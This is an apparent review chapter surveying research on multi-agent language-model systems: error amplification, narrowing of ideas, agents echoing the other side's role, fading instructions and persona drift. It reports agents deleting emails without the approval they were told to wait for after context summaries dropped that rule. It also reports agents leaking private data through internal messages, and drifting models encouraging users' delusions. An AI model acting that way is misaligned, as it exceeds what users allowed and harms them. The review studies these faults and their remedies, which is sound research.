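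### Independent teams and central coordinators

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. All the arrangements had the same total budget for reasoning. The table gives their "error amplification" factors, their average success rates, and how often agents failed to use a fact established earlier in the task.

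| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Earlier facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 1.0 | 46.6% | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent | They don't; a program joins their outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% | 24.1% |
| Decentralised | Each agent exchanges messages with all the others | 7.8 | 47.7% | 11.2% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 8.3% |
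| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | – |

A single agent already fails 53.4% of the time, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. The first row of team results therefore can't mean that independent teams make 17 times as many errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If one surviving error is enough to spoil the result, a team of n independent agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent. These independent teams had three agents, so under that condition they could fail at most three times as often.

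Kim and colleagues in fact define two kinds of amplification. The simpler one is

task-level amplification = team's error rate / single agent's error rate

The researchers put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply 1.18 (63.0 / 53.4) for independent teams and 1.01 (53.7 / 53.4) for centrally coordinated ones. The 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" factors, which use the tokens in each run's records to estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures. The paper describes this measure in words but gives no formula. The factor had no significant relationship with success after the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

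The independent agents also never read each other's work, so their result doesn't measure how errors pass from one agent to another. The program joined their outputs without a vote, which left every agent's mistakes in the final answer.

The omission rates are better evidence that a coordinator helps, since centrally coordinated teams left out earlier facts roughly a third as often as independent ones. But a coordinator can spread its own mistakes. In two packages with a central coordinator, Xie and colleagues found that a false claim planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one package and 15.9% in the other.

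### How often errors arise and how far they travel

Experiments that plant an error measure how far it spreads, but not how often a team would make such an error unprompted. When nobody pushed the wrong answer in Huang and colleagues' groups, only 0.6% of agents ended up with it. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that models seldom give on their own and counted no others, so this isn't the groups' overall error rate.

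Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied single agents, so their results concern errors that an agent passes to its own later steps. In a typical task, an agent finds a customer's account, adds a note, changes a renewal date and emails the owner, while other accounts have the same or similar names. The agent can start with the right account and later switch to another, or start with the wrong one and keep using it. The researchers measured these two errors separately.

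Across eight models, agents that started with the right record later acted on a wrong one in 18% of tasks. Locking in the first record the agent chose eliminated these switches, but it made errors more frequent when that record was wrong. When a wrong record was planted at the start of 1,280 runs, agents took 907 wrong actions without the lock and 2,746 with it, because the lock carried the mistake into every later step. A note in shared memory could have the same effect on a team of agents if they treat it as settled.

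Having a small second model reread the original request before each action reduced the wrong actions to 189. It also made the agents more cautious. The number of times they asked for clarification when they already had enough information rose from 743 to 2,056, and the share of tasks completed without error fell from 29.2% to 25.2%.

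## Does the range of ideas narrow, and can it be widened again?

Agents can pass on every fact correctly and still keep returning to the same few ideas. This repetition matters most when a developer asks a group of agents for research questions, story plots or product names, because the group is usually meant to produce more variety than one agent would.

### Word-for-word loops

The simplest form of narrowing is a loop in which two models repeat the same text. Maiti and colleagues started one of their conversations between Llama 2 13B and Mistral Nemo with a sentence about train stations at night. The models wrote about the atmosphere of stations, then about coffee shops, and then listed places the writer likes to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office, and so on.

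The set-up made such loops likely to start and persist. These models had no assistant training and only continued the text they received, and the most likely continuation of a repetitive list is more of the list. Each model read only the other's latest output, so it could not draw on earlier parts of the conversation to change the subject. Some conversations began to loop early and others only in the last few turns.

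Semantic collapse is harder to detect than such a loop because the wording keeps changing.

### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong and colleagues ran the longest test of semantic collapse. They put three copies of a model together and told each one that it existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do anything it liked, alone or with the others. The copies had no topic, task or roles. In each round, each copy wrote a message of up to 200 tokens, in random order, and could react to the others. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each for 1,000 rounds.

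The agents' vocabulary kept growing. In the last 200 rounds they still introduced 0.7 new words per 100, about twice as many as random draws from the same word frequencies would have produced. The meaning of the text changed much less. The average embedding distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.192. This distance rose early in the runs and then levelled off, with no reliable trend in the second half.

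Kong and colleagues measured the range of ideas, which distance from the start doesn't capture, with the Vendi score. It estimates how many clearly different passages a set of texts is equivalent to. Ten copies of one passage count as one, ten unrelated passages as ten, and five pairs of duplicates as five. A passage that partly overlaps in meaning with others adds a fraction. The researchers divided the result by the number of passages, so a set of ten scores between 0.1 and 1.

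They repeatedly drew ten fragments of 16 tokens from the first third of each run and ten from the last third. The average score fell from 0.716 to 0.696, which means that ten fragments were equivalent to about 7.2 distinct ones early in the run and 7.0 late in the run. The fall is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038) but tiny. Sixteen tokens is only about a dozen words, so the score could miss a narrowing in the range of whole arguments.

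A topic model gives stronger evidence. It sorts words that tend to occur together into topics, without using embeddings, and estimates the mix of topics in each block of ten rounds. The effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. It fell in all 60 versions of the analysis, which used between 10 and 50 topics and different random starts.

The models did not all narrow to the same ideas, which fits the model-specific endpoints described earlier. A classifier trained on shorter conversations was 97% accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a round, and its accuracy did not fall late in the runs.

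### How far is 0.192?

The distance between two texts depends partly on how much text goes into each embedding. A block of ten rounds contains at least 30 messages, and averages over many messages tend to be more alike than single messages. When Kong and colleagues compared single messages with the first message of a run, using a slightly different set of models, the distance at the 92nd message was 0.458. So the figure of 0.192 alone doesn't show that the agents were still saying the same things.

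The researchers also checked whether the distances track meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without being shown the distances. Pairs that were further apart got lower ratings, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. This suggests the embeddings order pairs sensibly, but the correlations don't show whether a distance of 0.192 is a small shift or a change of subject. Both raters were language models, and people might have judged the pairs differently.

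Human conversations on Reddit moved further from their starting point than the models' conversations did. Kong and colleagues sampled 2,000 threads, and in the 1,008 that were long enough, the 92nd comment was an average distance of 0.748 from the first, compared with 0.458 for the models. Across all the messages compared, the gap was 0.33, and adjusting for message length reduced it to between 0.21 and 0.25. The researchers also gave groups of agents six questions from the forum r/AskReddit and compared equal amounts of text. The human threads again moved further from their start (0.507 against 0.367) and had a much higher Vendi score (0.56 against 0.25).

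Three copies of a model thus produce a narrower range of ideas than a Reddit thread does. But a thread is an unusual conversation, because many commenters answer the opening question without replying to each other, and each newcomer brings new experience. The threads still had a wider range after the researchers adjusted for the number of contributors, but every group of agents had three members and the threads had more, so the adjustment relies heavily on its assumptions. Three people talking for the same length of time as the agents would be a fairer comparison.

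The lack of a topic is another reason to doubt that these results apply to ordinary use. Developers train assistants to carry out requests, and these agents had none. Phi-4's text fell into two clusters, one about clarifying tasks and structuring responses and the other about feedback, learning and implementation, which is roughly what an assistant might produce without a task. The runs that began with a Reddit question are a better guide to ordinary use, and they narrowed only slightly. The agents' Vendi score fell by an average of 0.015 from the early part of the text to the late part, while the human score rose by 0.025.

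### Leaving the topic but staying near the start

These results seem to conflict with reports of conversations that move away from where they began, but the studies used different starting points. Some of the conversations that Maiti and colleagues ran left their subject altogether. The debates that Ko and Geiping ran began in a shared region and separated within 20 turns towards endpoints typical of each model. Both sets of conversations opened with a text the researchers had chosen, whereas Kong and colleagues measured from the first ten rounds of the agents' own text. Those ten rounds contain at least 30 messages, so an entire 20-turn debate would fit inside them.

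Drift and narrowing could therefore be two stages of the same conversation. It could leave its assigned topic within 20 messages, reach a subject the model favours, and stay there for the next 1,000 rounds. Such a conversation would count as drifting if measured from the opening text, but as stable if measured from the first ten rounds.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) supports the second half of this account. It found that keywords from the first seven turns kept more of their influence on later text in conversations between models than in human ones. In Kong and colleagues' runs, a curve fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted how far the conversation would be from its start in the last 50, with an average error of 0.06. The prediction was far from exact, but it suggests that a developer can learn something about where a long run will settle from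 its opening.

### Thirteen attempts to widen the range

Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied. Most tests lasted 200 rounds, with three runs for each model and condition. They measured how far each conversation moved from its start and how far apart separate conversations were.

| Kind of change | What changed | Effect on the range of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | Temperature; longer replies; a penalty for words that bring a reply close to recent messages | No reliable gain, and large losses for two models at the highest temperature |
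| Prompts | Instructions not to repeat ideas, personas, assigned roles | No reliable gain, and some losses |
| Memory | No long-term memory; a more varied selection of old messages | No reliable gain, and GPT-4-mini's separate conversations became more alike |
| Make-up of the group | Three different models; 1, 5 or 10 agents; other software for running the agents | No reliable gain |
| Habits of the model | Less tendency to agree; versions with fewer safety refusals | No reliable gain |
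| Reinforcement learning | A reward for moving away from earlier messages | Separate conversations moved apart, but the text became nonsense |
| Outside perturbation | Unrelated text every 30 rounds | Temporary movement |

Temperature had the most striking effect. Raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by 36, but the average distance of conversations from their start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini showed the same pattern.

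The arithmetic of temperature explains the larger vocabulary. A temperature of T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives a sensible word a 90% chance and spreads the other 10% evenly over 1,000 unsuitable words. At a temperature of 2, the sensible word's chance is

√0.9 / (√0.9 + 1,000 × √0.0001) = 0.95 / 10.95 = 9%

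The sentence soon becomes incoherent, and the next agent must continue from it. At this setting the agents wrote jumbles of word fragments, several languages and pieces of code. Kong and colleagues suggest that agents cannot develop separate lines of thought from an incoherent context. Their measure of meaning probably contributed too, since long jumbles resemble one another and embeddings would place them close together.

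**Reinforcement learning** produced nonsense that scored as more diverse. The researchers had Qwen 7B write six candidate replies at each step and adjusted its weights to favour replies far from the last two rounds, the first three rounds and the other agents' current messages. The distance between separate conversations rose by 0.26, the only reliable gain of its kind in all the tests. But one conversation had filled up with variants of "next step" in English and Chinese, and another kept repeating "mathematical". Their embeddings were far apart because each conversation was stuck on different nonsense.

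These conversations also moved 0.40 farther from their starting points than ordinary ones did, mostly at the beginning. When measured from the second block of ten rounds instead of the first, the difference was 0.09 and could have been due to chance. The training rewarded distance, so it could also reward gibberish, which is far from ordinary prose. A penalty for straying too far from the original model did not prevent this.

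**Prompts** did better than the general verdict suggests. One prompt told the agents to treat their memory as a blacklist and to change at least three things each time, such as the topic, setting and format. All four models then moved further from their start, by an average of 0.054. Kong and colleagues count this as a failure because the gain was not reliable for any single model. But with three runs per condition, the study could easily miss a useful effect. Even GPT-4-mini's gain of 0.089, on a baseline of about 0.12, was not reliable. If the four results are independent, their average is 2.8 standard errors above zero. Choosing the most promising prompt after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, and standard errors from so few runs are rough, but the instruction deserves a larger test.

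That prompt did not move separate conversations further apart, so the agents drifted more without covering a wider range of ideas. Another prompt assigned the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper", who kept several lines of thought going. It reduced the distance from the start for GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4. It also told the agents that they were AI researchers in a brainstorming session, which gave them a subject to stick to. A shorter distance can mean either that the agents kept to the subject or that they ran out of ideas.

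**Reducing agreement** did not clearly widen the conversations either. Models are often sycophantic, meaning they tell other speakers what those speakers seem to want to hear, and this could make a group's ideas converge. The researchers altered Llama 3 8B's internal activity to weaken this tendency, which cut its preference for agreeable answers by 58% on a separate test. The change also made the model awkward. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, it began with "No" and then said that the statement was not open to disagreement. The result is evidence against sycophancy as the main cause of the narrowing in one small model, but agents with good reasons to disagree might behave differently.

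Mixing GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one group did not widen the range of ideas, even though the three models have different tendencies. A mixed group still receives no input beyond its own messages.

**Outside perturbations** are closest to what a person might add. Every 30 rounds, Kong and colleagues inserted unrelated passages into the prompts of GPT-4-mini agents. The conversations shifted and then returned to where they had been, as they would if an attractor were present. The attractor experiments described earlier did not include this kind of disturbance. But the program kept the agents' old messages in memory and did not save the inserted passages, so the stored history could have pulled the conversations back even if the model itself had no tendency to return. The test also provides little evidence about what would happen if a person or search tool kept supplying relevant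 facts.

### Is conversation the cause?

Kong and colleagues also ran a single agent that read only its own earlier output. The output's distance from its starting point rose and levelled off much as it did in the groups, and the difference between the single agent and a group of three was not reliable for any of four models. This pattern therefore does not require conversation.

The researchers suspect a feedback effect like the self-conditioning described earlier. They looked in Llama 3 8B for induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. In 61% of 759 cases where a word recurred, the model's top prediction was the word that had usually followed it before. The mechanism is plausible, but induction heads do this in all kinds of text, and the researchers did not test whether switching them off would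 widen the conversations.

Groups kept adding words while a lone agent's vocabulary stayed small, so the single-agent result does not show that conversation has no effect. In conversation, new wording can hide the narrowing from a reader who mistakes it for new ideas.

It also doesn't show that rereading old messages narrows the range. If rereading did, removing GPT-4-mini's long-term memory should have made its separate conversations more varied, but they became more alike. A useful control would be to send a model the same prompt 1,000 times in new conversations with no history. If those answers varied as little as the long runs did, the model's range would have been narrow from the start.

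### Copies that make the same choice

Some examples from Anthropic suggest that this is part of the explanation. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm of agents had to make something impressive, over half chose to build a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could have asked what the others were doing, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

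Anthropic says copies of a model differ only in their context and the software around them, so they tend to act alike when those match. Copies can make the same first choice of branch name or story title without any feedback from a long conversation. Anthropic presents these cases as examples and does not report how often copies made different choices. It expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and will not all be the same model.

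Identical choices can do harm even if each would be reasonable on its own. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

### Changing who reads what, and when

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, argue that the structure of the discussion matters more than the model. They had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics and write proposals, and ran 50 separate discussions per topic for each arrangement. Most of the groups used DeepSeek-V3. Leaderless groups of agents playing early-career researchers had a Vendi score of 8.08 (here not divided by the number of texts), compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. Five human experts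 who compared sets of proposals agreed with the score's ordering 87% of the time.

Two other arrangements helped. Discussions began with more variety than an ordinary discussion when agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's. When the researchers split agents into subgroups, variety recovered partway through and the agents kept criticising each other's ideas for longer. Going from three agents to seven helped little by comparison, raising the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

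Within a single discussion, the range of ideas grew from round to round, unlike in Kong and colleagues' runs, but these discussions were much shorter and had a topic to develop. The narrowing appeared across separate discussions, which tended to produce similar proposals.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes mainly from how agents interact rather than from a weakness of the model. Some of their own results limit that claim. GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement they tried, and dividing o1-mini agents into subgroups appeared to reduce variety, though that comparison also changed the agents' personas. Both groups' evidence fits a simpler account, in which the model limits the ideas available and the arrangement affects how many of them the agents use.

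Having agents write their ideas before reading each other's preserves variety that discussion might remove. None of Kong and colleagues' 13 interventions did this, and none restarted a conversation once it had settled. But their published averages suggest that several short conversations would probably cover more ground than one long one, at least with Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini. Separate conversations between Phi-4 agents were about 0.36 apart, while each was only about 0.17 from its own beginning. For GPT-4-mini, the figures were about 0.28 and 0.12.

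Small initial differences may be enough to make conversations diverge. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, separate Phi-4 conversations were still 0.45 apart. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the different names and identifiers given to agents in each run, which could send otherwise identical conversations in different directions.

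## Do agents keep their roles and instructions when the other speaker is a model?

An agent that negotiates for someone has to keep representing that person until the end. In one conversation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, a hotel's agent confirmed a king room for a Mr. Smith at $140. The customer's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then replied as if it were the hotel. It confirmed the same booking, wrote "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and said it looked forward to welcoming him to the Business Center Hotel.

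This is echoing, and the role flipping in CAMEL was an early example of it.

### How often buyers start to speak as sellers

Shekkizhar and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations over 66 configurations, pairing 22 versions of the customer's model with three versions of the seller's. The agents booked hotel rooms, traded cars or negotiated industrial supplies. In a fourth setting, an agent playing a patient consulted one playing a doctor.

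GPT-4o read each completed conversation and identified the first message, if any, in which an agent took the other side's role. Human reviewers agreed with its judgments 91% of the time. On a separate sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and three other judge models found it in 38% to 46%, so the rates in the table may be too low.

| Customer's or patient's model | Echoing in the three sales settings | Echoing in the medical setting |
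|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | None found |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | None found |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | None found |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |

How often some models echoed depended heavily on the setting. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Most models echoed less in the medical setting, though Llama 3.1 8B echoed more. The general improvement may be because a doctor and a patient have more clearly separate roles.

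About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed task, so a count of finished deals would not reveal echoing, in which an agent takes on the other speaker's role. In one conversation, a buyer running on OpenAI's o3 offered to supply the 100,000 battery cells it was supposed to buy. Echoing doesn't always hurt the customer. One car dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a car and $500 more for a backup camera. The buyer's agent replied like a salesperson, offering to "include" the camera for a total of $35,000. The dealer's agent accepted, which saved the buyer $1,000.

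Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which Shekkizhar and colleagues take as a sign that it develops as a conversation gets longer. But the conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it typically began near the end, when the agents were closing the deal. Confirmations and polite farewells mostly come from the seller, and a buyer may start using them whether the deal closes at turn 4 or turn 40. Varying how long the agents negotiate before the deal would distinguish the two explanations.

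### What reduced echoing

Written reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and more reasoning did not lower the rate further. In their reasoning, the models rarely checked whether the reply suited the agent's role.

Clearer role descriptions helped some models but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most susceptible one. Its echoing rate stayed above 60% even when its prompt said that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. However, the hotel prompts were a poor test of this remedy because all three versions told the customer's agent that it had "flexibility in pricing and room assignments" and would earn a commission, which sounds like a description of hotel staff. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 rarely echoed under similar prompts, so the wording can't be the whole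 cause.

The most effective remedy required every reply to have two fields, one for the agent's role and one for its message. The program passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9% with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers did not test the format on Gemini models, which had trouble combining it with tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of echoing, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the averages for all models.

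In a similar method that failed, the program reminded the agent of its role every few turns by adding a note to the agent's own last message in the history. Agents started copying the note into their replies, and it often increased the confusion. This resembles the self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment.

### Why a buyer might change sides

Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the models' training causes the echoing. Developers train assistants to serve whoever writes to them, so a model has much more practice as a hotel clerk than as a guest. Most of the echoing in the sales settings came from the customer's side, as we would expect if training were the cause. The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers tested 22 customer models and only three sellers.

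The conversation loop may add to the problem by labelling the other agent's messages "user", the label that normally marks the person a model is helping. One customer agent wrote in its reasoning that "the user wants me to book a hotel room", although the "user" was the hotel. Some apparent echoing could be an agent reporting to the customer it represents. This would explain "I've saved that offer for you", but not a customer agent's welcome to the Business Center Hotel.

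The absence of a person may matter too. A human clerk would probably ask why a guest was confirming the hotel's own booking, but the agents in these examples carried on. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not run the same negotiations with people, so they can't say how much a person would have helped.

### Instructions that fade within eight rounds

Another explanation is that an agent's instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested this with two copies of a chatbot given different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and another to reply with great joy. At each of eight rounds, the researchers went back to the history and replaced the latest message with a test question. A short program then scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that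 it was in French.

In 200 conversations with a copy of itself, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the copy's. It never saw the copy's prompt, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the messages. Echoing looks similar, but the agent adopts the other agent's role instead of its style.

Li and colleagues attribute the fading to a drop in the model's attention to the system prompt. When a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The total weight on the system prompt is therefore the prompt's share of the model's attention. In a smaller Llama 2 model, this share stayed fairly level within each message and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

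To test the explanation, they raised the share artificially with a method called split-softmax. It replaces the system prompt's share π with

π^k, where k is between 0 and 1

and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. If the system prompt has 4% of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to √0.04, or 20%, and everything else shrinks from 96% to 80%. The model then followed its instructions better, which supports the explanation. But it also did worse on general-knowledge questions, and the larger the increase, the greater the loss. Repeating the system prompt before each message had a similar cost. It worked better late in a conversation, while split-softmax worked better early on.

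### Drifting away from the assistant

Besides the role set by its system prompt, a chat model has a default character from training, the helpful assistant. Researchers later studied whether models drift away from that character too.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions as itself and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, and subtracted the characters' average activations from the default assistant's. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

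Another model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away when the simulated user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In some case studies, a drifting model encouraged a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts.

The drift depended on more than the length of the conversation. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. After Qwen had played a criminal information broker, a series of ordinary how-to questions returned it to the assistant's usual range, and it then refused about half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

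When two models converse unsupervised, neither can be relied on to ask a practical question. Each model's latest input is the other's message, so if both are writing in a mystical tone, each could prompt the other to continue in it.

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping. If h is the model's activation, v the axis and τ a chosen minimum position, the program computes

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

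If the axis has length 1 and the minimum is 10, capping moves a reply at position 7 up by 3 along the axis and leaves a reply at 12 unchanged. When prompts assigned a malicious character, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. It requires access to a model's internals, and none of the tested models was a frontier or reasoning model.

Capping might make echoing worse. If the training explanation is right, a buyer that starts to sound like a hotel clerk is falling back into the assistant character, and a stronger pull towards that character would make the buyer harder to play. Neither group of researchers tested this.

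### Long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured how much agents sounded like a standard assistant at several points in 57 real coding sessions with people. At each point they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy so the question could not affect later measurements. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3, giving high scores to answers like "I don't have preferences" and low scores to an enthusiastic vote for Python.

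In the main comparison, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after one long session than after meaningless filler of the same length. Across the 57 sessions, the change appeared by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly, which suggests an early shift to a new level more than steady fading. The models continued to identify themselves as AI, so the change was mainly in their tone and their willingness to state preferences.

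The size of the effect is uncertain. The average gap in the larger test was 0.165 points when scored by one judge model, but across five judges, the average was above zero for some and below zero for others. The judges' scores matched better on which models drifted most.

A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to the top of the scale. It said that they were AI assistants without aesthetic preferences, which practically answers a question about a favourite language. The reminder also restored compliance with output formats, but so did a similar exchange that didn't mention the assistant's character. The reminder may therefore work by interrupting the session's style rather than by restoring the assistant's identity.

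### Rules that summaries leave out

Long sessions often outgrow a model's context. The software then has a model summarise the history and replaces it with the summary, a step called compaction. Ding and colleagues found that compaction barely changed the assistant character, with an average shift of 0.03 points over 169 summaries, but specific rules are much more easily lost.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before its history was summarised. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the instruction to wait, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. Restating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions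 with deletions to 13. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

In a wider test, summaries kept an average of 17% of the rules that Wang and colleagues inserted into long histories. They had built many of these histories by joining unrelated conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from an early conversation as out of date. But summaries also lost rules in real coding sessions, where the rules came from the original task and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

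*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do when a summary of their history leaves out a rule. Seven models each handled nine tasks with a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later received a request that would break it. None broke the rule while the full history was in context, but they broke it 30% of the time after the history was summarised. In 81 summarised runs checked by three judge models, the agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, and broke it in 40% of runs when the summary left it out. When the models had never been given a rule, they took the same forbidden actions 47% of the time, so losing a rule had nearly the same effect as never receiving one.

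Violations rose by 50 percentage points for ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Training partly protects the second kind of rule, while a spending limit is stated only in the model's context.

Chen also had some models act on summaries that other models had written. The table shows how often they broke company rules, with 15 runs per combination.

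| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek V4 Flash acting | GLM 5.1 acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM appeared safe when it used its own summaries but broke the rule in about half the runs when it used another model's. Chen concludes that the summariser determines the outcome and the acting model does not. The first row suggests that both matter, since the same summariser led to violations in 33% of runs when Claude was the acting model and 93% when DeepSeek was. An agent's compliance in a pipeline can therefore depend on a model it never exchanges messages with.

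Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% without a summary to 78% after four summaries. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), three rounds of summarising lost 53% of 20 unusual project requirements. The model then used common defaults, such as Python 3.12 where the project required 3.11, without mentioning any doubt. Bartlett's readers similarly turned canoes into boats.

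### Keeping a rule in force

One remedy is to keep rules out of the summary and add them back word for word, which Chen calls pinning. Pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues had a model collect the rules in a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of them.

Pinning would probably do little to prevent echoing, because it keeps an instruction in the context but doesn't ensure that the model follows it. The agents in Chen's experiment obeyed their rules as long as they could read them, whereas the echoing agents abandoned their roles even though those roles were in the system prompt throughout.

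A safety rule can also gradually stop governing what a team of agents does, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. For example, one agent has permission to read a file, but the agent it delegates to edits it. They replayed 4,979 recorded runs in which agents handled private information. Filtering only the final answer reduced leaks in that answer from 27.2% to 2.9% of runs, but private information still passed through internal messages or shared memory in 68.8%. Checking every transfer cut these internal leaks to 4.6%.

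The replay shows where a check is needed, but not that the agents followed their rules less over time, since they might have leaked information from the start. Because the agents' messages were recorded, they also couldn't react when the check removed something. A strict version of the check removed all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain, while versions that distinguished between types of information kept it.

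### Losing the topic

An agent can keep its role and obey every rule while the conversation wanders off. This fault has had the least attention, and none of these studies tested a remedy for it. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Hafez and colleagues, who calculate how much a message helps to predict what comes next:

score = 1 − (uncertainty after reading the message / uncertainty before reading it)

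The score measures how much a reply reduces uncertainty about the next message. If the next message has 4 bits of uncertainty given the earlier one, and reading the reply in between reduces that to 3 bits, the reply scores 25%. When Hafez and colleagues replaced real replies with replies from other turns of the same conversations, the typical score fell by 87% to 92%, so the measure does respond to misplaced replies. But only eight of their conversations were between models, and they have not tested whether the measure can detect drift as it happens.

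A monitor that compares each message only with the previous one would probably miss the most natural way to lose a topic. When the conversation about the bridge drifted to the quarrymen's songs, each reply followed from the one before, so each could score well even though the leaflet was no closer to being finished. To catch this, a monitor would have to compare each message with the original assignment as well as the previous message.

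## Do more capable models drift less?

Newer models show some of these faults less often. Groups of Mythos 5 agents used hidden facts that other models' groups missed, and GPT-5 echoed less than GPT-4o. But most of these experiments tested a few models once. The longest series of comparable results comes from a simpler test, in which two copies of a model talk with no task. Anthropic has reported such conversations for several generations of Claude models. They show what each model drifts toward when nothing outside the conversation directs it, but they don't measure factual errors, since nobody checks what the copies tell each other.

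### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a long report on a model's tests, for Claude Opus 4. In it the company described a "spiritual bliss attractor state" that copies of the model reached when they talked to each other. Bowman and Fish, in *Claude Finds God*, an interview from July 2025, explain how they came across it at Anthropic. Fish had set up many open-ended conversations between copies, with as little steering as possible, and then sorted them by topic and mood. Basically all of them took the same course:

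1. The copies turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy.
2. They began thanking each other, at growing length.
3. They reached a state of mystical joy, with mantras and spiral emojis. In long conversations this faded into calm and then near-silence, with many empty turns followed by, say, a single candle emoji.

Bowman wrote prompts meant to draw out apocalyptic prophecy in the style of a computer terminal, a genre people had been posting online from conversations between Claude models. He got almost none of it, and the bliss kept appearing. Giving the copies a topic didn't prevent the bliss either. They would discuss the topic, reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then go on to bliss.

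Models also entered the bliss state in automated tests that gave them specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. According to a passage from the card that a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted, this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. That is much less often than in free conversation, so a task seems to give considerable protection, but 13% is a lot for behaviour unrelated to the task.

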